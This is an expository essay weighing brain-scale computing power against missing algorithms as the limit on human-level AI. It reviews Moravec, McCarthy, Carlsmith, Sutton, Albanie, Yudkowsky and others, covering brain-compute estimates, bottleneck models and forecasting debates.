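# Brain-scale computing power versus algorithm discovery as the limit on human-level AI

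## What the dispute is about and the numbers it uses

In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the Stanford student Hans Moravec argued that the computers then available for artificial intelligence (AI) research were about a million times too slow to match the human brain. His adviser, John McCarthy, replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the obstacle to human-level AI is a lack of computing power or not knowing what to program.

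The dispute matters for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Computing power has grown along a fairly smooth curve for decades. Forecasters who think it is the limit can estimate a date by extending that curve, but those who think an idea is missing have no comparable trend to use. "Human-level AI" roughly means a system that can do about what a person can across intellectual tasks, but forecasters define it differently, so it is only fair to judge each forecast by its own definition.

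### Operations, training and running

The common unit is the operation, one elementary calculation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. Older writers more often used MIPS, millions of instructions per second, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 (100 trillion) instructions per second.

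An instruction and a FLOP are different units of computing work. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange that the economist Robin Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg objected that MIPS figures depend heavily on the benchmark and chip design. He then largely dropped the objection because estimates for the brain are accurate only to within a factor of ten anyway. But changing the unit can change an estimate by more than that. In 1996, Robert Freitas put the brain at about 10^14 bits per second, divided by the 64 bits that a large supercomputer handled at a time, and got about 10^12 FLOP/s.

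That example comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's survey of earlier estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He also warns that memory and the rate at which information can move around the machine matter as well as speed. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step because he had nowhere to store the 10,000 terabytes describing the strengths of its connections.

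An algorithm is the method a program follows. In a neural network, which is a large web of adjustable numbers, the algorithm includes both the network's design and the procedure for adjusting the numbers. During training, the computer runs the network repeatedly on examples and changes the numbers a little each time. Running the model means using it after training. ResNet-152, a network that sorts photographs into categories, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. On a machine working at a steady 10^14 FLOP/s, classifying a picture would take a ten-thousandth of a second, and training would take a little over a day.

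Comparisons with the brain concern the computing power needed to run an AI system. A computer could match the brain's speed and still be far too slow to train the software it would run. Training also makes the two sides of the 1976 argument harder to separate because, as Carlsmith points out, it turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to make. Computing power can now do some of what McCarthy would have called programming.

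### How much computing the brain's work amounts to

The estimates behind the best-known forecasts mostly lie between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for his Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) report and found that whole range plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He notes that he is not a neuroscientist and asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative.

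The estimate Carlsmith trusts most counts signals between brain cells, and he summarizes it in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, joined at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals arriving at synapses every second. If working out the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The same total, divided among the neurons, would allow 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute whether each one fires, which is enough for most of the simplified models that neuroscientists use. Learning might require more computation, and Carlsmith counts it among his larger uncertainties.

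A different approach takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) does this with the retina and gets 10^14. Physics limits the brain to about 2×10^22 irreversible operations a second, because erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain runs on about 20 watts. The research group AI Impacts estimated how much traffic the brain's connections carry, looked at how fast computers with similar traffic are, and got a range of 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

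Agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them come from counting signals and would all be wrong if that is the wrong way to measure what a brain does. In 1976, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, and got 4×10^13 bits per second, against at most 10^7 for the laboratory's PDP-10 computer. (The ratio is closer to four million than to his rounded figure of one million.) *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, multiplies 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal to get about 10^17. Bostrom's firing rate is a hundred to a thousand times the one Carlsmith prefers. Many published estimates use this method, and Carlsmith found that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates.

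The estimates have also changed over time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his own rose from 10^12 in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. Copying the brain's machinery, instead of matching its performance, takes much more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimates for simulating a brain range from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 FLOP/s, for one that follows single molecules.

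A brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is a claim that this much computing power is enough to run the right program. It doesn't rule out a cleverer program that needs only a thousandth as much. Carlsmith compares his task to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is an old one. If the old bridge is made of brick, you can count its bricks and learn that 100,000, say, will do, but not the fewest that would do, because nobody has shown that the old bridge is efficient. If it is made of steel, asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to it hardly makes sense until somebody says what the comparison is for.

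### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the input that would bring human-level AI forward the most if it increased while the others stayed fixed. Whether there is a single bottleneck depends on how the inputs combine. For example, computing power C might be 2 and the quality of algorithms A might be 6 on some scale.

In one simple model, performance P equals the scarcer of two inputs, computing power C and algorithm quality A, so P = min(C, A). If C is 2 and A is at least 6, then P is 2. If human-level AI needs a P of 6, computing power is the bottleneck until C reaches 6. Doubling computing power raises P to 4, but even a millionfold improvement in the algorithms leaves P at 2. Under this model, the question has a definite answer, and two people who name different bottlenecks cannot both be right.

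Now let performance be the product, P = C × A, which is 12, and put human level at 24. Doubling either the computing power or the quality of the algorithms reaches human level. More of one always makes up for a shortage of the other, so we can only ask which input would raise performance more if we spent a little more on it. If a million dollars buys 50% more computing power or 10% better algorithms, P rises to 18 or to 13.2, and computing power is the better purchase. If chips became expensive enough, or better algorithms cheap enough, algorithms would be the better purchase, even though the two inputs would still combine in the same way.

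Economists have a formula that contains both models as special cases. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI companies. Their inputs are the computing power K that a company spends on research and the labour L of its researchers, and the output F is the effective effort that goes into improving algorithms:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

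Here γ is the weight on computing power, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches the minimum of the two inputs. At σ = 1, it becomes a product, K^γ × L^(1−γ). Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of either can make up for a shortage of the other.

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is between 0 and 1, a fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on how fast algorithms can improve, though the ceiling may be high. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, calculates how much the pace could rise with unlimited researchers and fixed computing power. If the two inputs have equal weights, the pace could at most double when σ is 0.5, rise about sixfold when σ is 0.7, and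 rise 32-fold when σ is 0.83. When σ is 1, there is no ceiling. The value of σ is hard to measure, and a modest change in it can make the difference between a tight bottleneck and none.

In his 1998 commentary, Hanson asked Moravec for a function that would give the rate of successful research from the speed of the machines and the number of researchers. Twenty-seven years later, that relationship is still poorly measured. Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and measured how far each company shifted from staff towards computing power as computing got cheaper relative to wages. One version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power easily replace each other. The other version assumes that research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size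 of its largest models. It gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests that the scarcer input limits research.

Those results are based on 27 observations and on the assumption that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training in every year. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu decline to say which version is correct, and choosing one would be rash.

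### Necessary, sufficient, or date-setting

People who argue about brain-scale hardware, meaning a machine that matches some stated estimate of the brain's operations per second, often shift between three claims. The first is that the hardware is necessary, meaning that nothing slower could do what a person does. The second is that it is sufficient, meaning that once it exists, human-level AI will follow with no further discovery or a negligible amount. The third is that it sets the date, meaning that if the machines came ten years later, human-level AI would also come about ten years later.

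In practice, people accept some of these claims without accepting others. McCarthy denied that faster machines were necessary, yet he granted that the shortest path might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. Moravec, pressed by Hanson in 1998, called computer power "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, but allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed a few researchers an enormous machine overnight. His claim was about timing, and it falls well short of saying that computing power is enough. Bostrom wrote in the same year that superintelligence needs software as well as hardware. Some years later, he explained in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to a critic, that a figure for the brain's processing power estimates the hardware needed to copy human thought and does not measure intelligence. He added that the software problem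 seemed the harder one. Carlsmith's 10^15 is a still more modest claim about what would be enough if the right software existed, and he draws no date from it.

Different historical evidence would count against each claim. If machines exceed an estimate of the brain's computing power and no human-level AI appears, that is evidence against sufficiency, unless the estimate was too low, but not against necessity. A program that matched people on a machine far below the estimates would be evidence against necessity. The date-setting claim is harder to refute, because it is compatible with a long delay between hardware and AI as long as the delay is roughly constant. Testing it requires knowing how long a delay its proponents expected, and many of them never gave a number.

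The literature contains four views of the bottleneck. Moravec held that hardware determines the pace of progress, with programs improving about as fast as researchers get better machines. McCarthy held that the right algorithms are missing and that more speed alone may never supply them. Other researchers hold that programs lack knowledge, data and experience, so a program with a fast machine and a sound method may still not know enough about the world. The fourth view, which Moravec also put forward in 1976, is that more hardware leads to better algorithms, because people with faster machines can test rival schemes that they could previously only argue about.

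## The view that computing power sets the pace

### Octopuses and aeroplanes

Moravec began his 1976 essay by arguing that evolution had produced intelligence several times from separate starting points. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, a tiny water animal with a net of nerves and no brain. Yet in a film he cites, an octopus tries to get a lobster out of a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its den several times, then wraps three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulls. Birds and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and birds do their more difficult learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals don't have. Since such different brains ended up with similar abilities, Moravec thought intelligence might be easier to build than his colleagues assumed. By his account, the animals he placed near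 human level all had about a hundred billion neurons, while a bee has a million and a slug a thousand.

Evolution found these designs by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. That it found several suggests that there is more than one route to intelligence, but not that engineers with fast computers would find one quickly. Brain size alone doesn't determine ability among animals either. Moravec wrote that elephants have brains about six times the size of ours and that sperm whales have the largest in the world. He attributed human dominance not to raw power but to culture, which lets people build on what others have learned.

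Moravec's better-known analogy is with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Inventors with weak engines, such as Samuel Langley with his steam-powered aircraft, struggled. With a strong enough engine, even a shingle will fly, and designers can then improve the wings by experimenting with poor aircraft that do get off the ground. Moravec thought AI researchers were in Langley's position. He wrote that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known but the machines were too slow to run them, so researchers were spending their time looking for more efficient methods that might not exist.

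Moravec illustrated the shortage of computing power with vision. One of the simplest operations in a vision program is subtracting the local average brightness from each point of a picture. The PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to do this for a picture of 256 by 256 points, even with carefully hand-written code, so a picture of a million points would take 160 seconds. Moravec reckoned that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations on million-point pictures every second, which makes it 1.6 million times as fast as the PDP-10. He then reduced this figure by roughly a factor of ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

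Moravec thought the shortage of computing power was obvious, and that few people talked about it because of wishful thinking, fear that funders would decide AI was impractical, and snobbery. Many leading researchers wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, so that once somebody discovered the laws of intelligence, building the machine would be trivial. He thought AI was closer to rocketry, where Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun made progress by building rockets.

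The flight analogy assumes that AI has an equivalent of the shingle, a crude method that would work on a fast enough machine. Moravec asserted that such methods existed for most problems but didn't list them, and if he was wrong, more computing power would not have helped.

### The retina calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) made his later estimate by scaling up from the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina contains about 100 million neurons, and a million nerve fibres carry its results to the brain. Each fibre signals differences in light that indicate an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten complete images per second.

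Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a similar video image. Matching the retina would therefore take

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain would therefore take

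1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec gives only rough volumes, describing the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, the brain would be only 30,000 times as large, about a third of his estimate, but a factor of three hardly matters in a calculation like this.

An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require knowing what a single neuron computes. Paul Hughes, a commenter on Moravec's paper, objected that microtubules, tiny structures inside neurons, might also be computing, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that his figure already included whatever happens inside the retina's cells, because he had started from what the whole retina accomplishes. His estimate of 100 million MIPS, spread over the brain's 100 billion neurons, allows each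 one 1,000 instructions per second. He admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he was assuming efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time.

The weakest part of Moravec's estimate is the step from the retina to the rest of the brain. In the same commentary, Sandberg pointed out that the retina is highly optimized, has a repetitive structure and has to be flat to work. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and could have much more computing power for its size. For his own estimate, Sandberg divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons each. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 signals a second on each link and one instruction per signal, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

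Sandberg also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten or a hundred times too small. His ratios actually imply that it was too large, because multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by them gives only 1 million to 10 million MIPS. This objection therefore lowers the estimate, although his other objection raises it.

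Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical of the brain and said he would use another part if he had programs to compare it with. But he defended scaling by volume. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one, with the same materials and energy, so he expected it to get as much computing as possible out of each cubic centimetre. His estimate for the brain could be too high, because the retina has to be thin and transparent and vision matters a great deal to survival, so evolution may have packed an unusual amount of computing into it. The estimate could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent and evolution may have found better designs there. He had no evidence to choose between these possibilities. He also rejected Sandberg's method of counting signals, because the same number of signals can accomplish very different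 amounts depending on how the circuit is organized.

Two decades later, Markus Meister, a retina specialist at the California Institute of Technology, was sympathetic to scaling up from the retina to get an upper limit on how hard the brain would be to simulate, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). He didn't see the retina as especially simple compared with other neural circuits, though he thought it probably changes less with experience. It probably has a hundred types of cell (Moravec had mentioned five kinds of neuron) and uses almost every known neurotransmitter, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Meister expected human-level AI to need less computing than that upper limit, partly because the brain uses huge numbers of unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity.

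Carlsmith was more doubtful of retina-based estimates. He gave them less weight than estimates based on counting signals because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and because it is unclear how much computing power would fully reproduce what it does. Detecting edges and movement may be only part of its job. Some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, though he considered them weak evidence.

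An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power would not refute the claim that computing power sets the pace. Moravec reckoned that computers in the late 1990s were doubling in power every year. At that rate, being wrong by a factor of a hundred changes the date of brain-scale hardware by less than seven years. His view would be weakened much more if faster machines did not lead to better programs.

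### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec supported this view with a list of what programs could do on computers of different speeds. His examples came mostly from robot vision, his own field, with some from reading and speech.

| Computer speed | What programs could do, according to Moravec |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot against a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches in an image, as cruise missiles did; read most printed text |
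| 100 MIPS | Follow a road; learn unusual typefaces from examples; transcribe speech using a vocabulary of several thousand words |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

These are speeds for working in real time. Programs could already find objects in clutter on a 10-MIPS computer, but they took about an hour. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take about four seconds.

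Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. At 1 MIPS, hand-tuned programs worked best. At 100 MIPS, programs could weigh so many hypotheses, with so many adjustable numbers, that learning those numbers from examples worked better than having a programmer set them. Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuits. It learned to recognize words from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec expected this trend to continue. He imagined factories training robot software on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, then copying the result into every robot.

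One objection to this view was that AI had made little progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers had become about 100,000 times more powerful. Moravec answered that AI programs had received almost none of that power. A typical program ran at about 1 MIPS for the whole thirty years, a speed he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

AI researchers' computers stayed at roughly 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s because the money available for each machine fell as fast as computers got cheaper. In the mid-1960s, Moravec wrote, American defence funding after Sputnik gave researchers access to machines costing $10 million. They had million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Meanwhile the number of researchers grew. Some AI laboratories did have a Connection Machine, a computer with thousands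 of small processors, but these were hard to use for anything that didn't fit their grid layout. Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one in 1992 and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 MIPS from the computer on his desk.

By 1990, 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, and there was no reason to buy anything slower. The power available to a program then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read text and recognize speech well enough to be useful, and robots drove themselves across the country. Moravec wrote that approaches long ago dismissed as fruitless were suddenly producing results.

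This is the best evidence for Moravec's view, because it concerns timing. AI stalled while its computers got no faster, and improved when they did. Chess was an exception that fits his account, since chess programs kept improving during the stall and their programmers had access to supercomputers. But this is a single episode, and outside chess he had no measure of AI ability to compare with his curve of computer speed. Speed also wasn't the only change. Sphinx II needed its recordings and a statistical method for learning from them, so its success can't be credited to faster chips alone.

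### Did speed cause the progress?

The choice of fields is also a problem. As Hanson objected in 1998, many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and handwriting because they expected these subjects to need a lot of computing, and had worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. It is therefore unsurprising that faster computers helped most in the fields these researchers had avoided.

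In some of those fields, the task itself requires speed. A robot following a road has to process each image before the next arrives, or it will drive off the road. Faster computers clearly improve performance there. But running a program a thousand times faster will not enable it to understand a story if it couldn't understand it at all before.

Moravec did have one good example without a deadline. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. On a 1-MIPS machine, the same run would have taken almost five years, and few researchers would have waited. The extra speed made a reasoning program useful in practice, but this is one program working on one kind of problem.

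In the commentary on Moravec's paper, Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, gave the Fifth Generation project as an example on the other side. The project had heavily promoted how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. Duch considered speed necessary for intelligence but thought the machine also needed the right structure. Moravec replied that his colleagues still underestimated scale. He pointed out that the human brain is only about a thousand times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. By his estimate, computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. This is a good argument that speed is necessary, which Duch had already accepted.

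To find out what speed contributed, researchers would need to run the old program on the new computer and the new program on the old one. Moravec did not report such comparisons. The text-reading programs that ran at 10 MIPS used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while the later ones at 100 MIPS learned from examples. Because the computer and the method changed together, his list can't show how much each contributed. Perhaps the extra speed made learning practical, but somebody still had to work out how to do it.

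### The Bitter Lesson

A later argument for computing power doesn't need an estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, best known for his work on reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton's explanation starts with the length of a research project. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but over a few years a researcher's computer seems more or less fixed, so the natural way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the subject. This works, and researchers enjoy it. Over a slightly longer period, however, much more computing power becomes available. The program is now complicated and badly suited to using that power, so its progress levels off. A simpler program that can use it then overtakes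 the first, which Sutton says is bitter for the people who built the first one.

Besides chess and Go, he gives the example of speech recognition. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that did far more computation. Similarly, in computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or particular shapes, whereas modern neural networks learn from examples what to look for. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can keep using more computation indefinitely, namely search, which means trying out large numbers of possibilities, and learning.

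Sutton argues that the best algorithm depends on how much computing power is available. Researchers with slow computers could be right to prefer a program full of expert knowledge, and the same choice could be wrong ten years later. He doesn't claim that hardware is enough. A program of fixed rules gains nothing from a bigger computer if it has nothing more to compute. In his account of speech recognition, computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Finding a way to use it was a discovery about algorithms.

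The winning programs also still contained human design. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. People built that in because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply posted the following week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks linked Sutton's essay to a current fashion for putting massive computing power into learning networks instead of designing any specialized structure. Convolution is a specialized structure, and the vision networks that use it are one of Sutton's examples of success.

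I would trust the lesson more if it came with a list of failures.

Sutton chose fields in which methods that relied on computation had already succeeded, and he doesn't count the general methods that received more computing power and still failed. Logical inference, which the Fifth Generation machines ran quickly, might be one example. Researchers also have to choose a method before they know how well it will work on a much larger computer, and "use search and learning" leaves most of that choice open.

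### Albanie's restatement

In his year-end letter *Reflections on 2025*, Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI models, calls this position the "Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec's 1976 essay (Albanie, 2025). As a computer vision researcher at Oxford, he had spent months designing specialized network structures. In early 2021, he was shocked when a simple system that used far more computation in its initial training beat his approach.

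Albanie thinks people accept the theory only after something like this happens in a field they know well. He writes that it happened for many senior engineers in 2025. Colleagues who had been publicly sceptical in 2023 and 2024 quietly began using AI models in their daily work.

Albanie states the case more strongly than Sutton did. Sutton allowed that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but Albanie writes that search and learning at scale beat hand-engineered cleverness "every time". Albanie also calls Moravec's claim that AI progress keeps pace with researchers' access to faster hardware one of the most consequential sentences in the literature. He predicts that the hardware due in the next few years will make the computer clusters of 2025 look like pocket calculators, so if Moravec was right, AI is not about to reach a plateau.

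The system that beat Albanie in 2021 had an advantage in training compute, the total number of operations used to train it. Moravec's 1998 estimate of 100 million MIPS was a speed for running a finished program, so it can't be used to predict a date under the newer version of the theory.

Albanie's evidence about his colleagues also doesn't show how much of the improvement in models came from larger computers and how much from better training methods. An engineer has good reason to stop dismissing a model once it can repair her code, but she can't tell from the repaired code what made the model better.

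## The view that the right algorithms are missing

### Sixty programmers for fifty years

A quarter of a century before Moravec's essay, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered what a computer would need to pass for a person in typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he concluded that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He thought computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

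Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and Turing preferred the low end. He thought most of that storage held visual impressions, and that 10^9 digits would be enough to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind judge. Engineers could already build a memory of 10^7 digits with the techniques of 1950, a hundredth of what he thought would be enough.

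Turing himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce

60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits,

which would roughly fill the memory he had allowed. This assumes that people write everything the machine knows by hand and never throw any of it away. Turing wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. Researchers would teach one such program, see how well it learned, change its design and try again. He compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a remedy.

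His comparison of speeds overrated the computer, because the brain's 10^11 neurons all work at the same time. If each electronic part could do the work of a thousand neurons, a computer would still have needed a hundred million parts working at once to match the brain. But this mistake doesn't affect his point about programming, since programmers would still have had to write the same billion digits for a faster computer.

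### McCarthy's challenge

In his reply to Moravec, McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. Moravec had also claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

McCarthy then calculated from Moravec's own numbers, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, that the laboratory's existing computer could fully process a million-point picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. A newer model, the KL-10, would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it.

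This is the best argument in the exchange because it doesn't depend on computer speed. A computer too slow to steer a car can still work on a photograph for two days and then list the objects in it. If nobody could write a program that did this, the right algorithm was missing.

Moravec could still have argued that a slow computer can delay the discovery of a method even if it is fast enough to run the finished program. A researcher whose program takes two days to run gets fewer than 200 attempts a year, and finding a method that works can take many attempts. The delay is worse if the program has to learn from examples, because at two days a picture, a thousand pictures take more than five years.

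McCarthy still held this view when he wrote *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), a list of questions and answers for the general public. In his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought the abilities of computers depended on which mental mechanisms programmers understood. Programs already had some abilities that children don't develop until their teens, yet they lacked others that two-year-olds have.

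Moravec explained this uneven pattern differently. In the 1998 commentary on his paper, he wrote that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reach full intelligence through conscious thought. He argued that most of what people do intuitively is unconscious and takes trillions of operations a second as well as a huge store of knowledge. If so, computers lacked a two-year-old's abilities because those abilities need more computing power than a teenager's algebra does.

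McCarthy also held that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to do as well as a person, its programmers don't understand the task. This position is very hard to refute, because if a program reached human level on an enormous computer, he could still say that its designers had missed a way to do it with less computation. He might be right, but the program that needs the least computation may not be the one people find first. He had in effect conceded this in 1976, when he allowed that the shortest path might include much faster machines.

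In a 1998 commentary, Duch cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as an effort that promoted speed and achieved little. He also listed problems that speed had not solved, including how to represent complicated knowledge, time and space, and how to give a machine common sense. Researchers who simulated the brain instead could model a few neurons realistically or many crudely, and the crude ones couldn't do the same job. However, by Moravec's estimate, no computer had reached brain scale by 1998. The Fifth Generation project's failure is therefore evidence that faster hardware doesn't automatically bring progress, since it may only speed up the wrong program, but it can't settle whether brain-scale hardware would be enough.

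### Yudkowsky's argument from 20 watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, attacked the practice of using the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive. His main target was a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. He wrote his argument as a dialogue with a series of forecasters, including an imaginary Moravec who expects AI around 2010. Readers disputed whether the real Moravec ever predicted this.

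Yudkowsky argues that when human-level AI arrives depends on three things. The amount of computing power available each year is easy to plot. How much people know about building minds is much harder to measure. And almost nobody has any idea how much computing power human-level AI would take at a given level of knowledge. As people learn more, they need less computing power, while the amount available keeps rising, so at some point there will be enough. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is safe to predict that human-level AI will come, but not to predict the date.

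Suppose computing power doubles every two years, and today's methods would need 100,000 times the computing power that exists now. If better methods halve that requirement every year, there will be enough in about 11 years. If they halve it only once a decade, it will take about 28 years. If they halve it every year but the requirement starts at ten billion times what exists now, it will take about 22 years. Hardware improves at the same rate in all three cases, so a forecaster can't work out which date to expect from the hardware trend alone.

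Yudkowsky argues that an estimate of the brain's computing power shows only how much computation evolution's design uses, and that engineers will build something different. He compares computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that neurons and chips use electricity in completely different ways. Yudkowsky expects brains and AI programs to differ just as much in how they use computation, and he thinks comparing their computing power seems reasonable only because we know so little about either.

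The analogy goes too far. A program moved to a more efficient chip uses less energy but still has to perform the same operations. The number of operations is therefore more closely connected to what a program can do than its energy use is. But two programs can do the same job with very different numbers of operations, so Yudkowsky is right that the brain's number of operations doesn't give a date for human-level AI.

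Yudkowsky is also confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind that uses less computation than the brain. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does at the speed of perception can involve only about 100 steps in a row. The brain compensates by using a vast number of neurons at once. A computer chip can perform a billion steps in a row every second. It can simulate many slow neurons by updating them in turn, but neurons can't always do the chip's work, because in some calculations each step needs the result of the one before. Some tasks that take the brain a lot of computation should therefore take a computer much less. He adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than physics allows, and he sees no reason to think evolution did better with the brain's software.

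This argument is about what designers could do if they understood intelligence well. The first people to build human-level AI may understand intelligence poorly and so need more computing power than the brain uses. Yudkowsky thinks human-level AI could require more or less computing power than the brain uses, but he objects to treating the brain's figure as the middle of the range.

### Can hardware still narrow down the date?

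The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He accepted that progress also depends on researchers and time, but pointed out that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while human research effort had grown by only a few. If computing power has changed more than the other inputs, forecasters should pay most attention to it.

Shulman also thought that hardware could rule out some possibilities. Evolution produced human intelligence using a finite amount of computation, and engineers have advantages over evolution, so human-level AI is unlikely to need vastly more than evolution used. A computer less powerful than an insect's brain is also unlikely to be enough. He suggested spreading the probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude in between. If there were 20 of them, and computing power passed through five in a decade, there would be a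 25% chance of human-level AI in that decade. If computing power then stopped growing, the chance each year would fall.

This is a good answer to the claim that hardware provides no information about timing. It gives a probability instead of a date, and it doesn't require an exact estimate of the brain's computing power. But it assumes that the probability is spread evenly, and a major discovery could suddenly lower the amount of computing power needed.

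Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, objected that a constant number of researchers doesn't mean a constant stock of algorithms, because discoveries accumulate. She asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, could compete with the language model GPT-3 on any computer, however large. If it couldn't, we can't describe the newer algorithm as saving a fixed amount of computing power, because no amount would make the old one equivalent.

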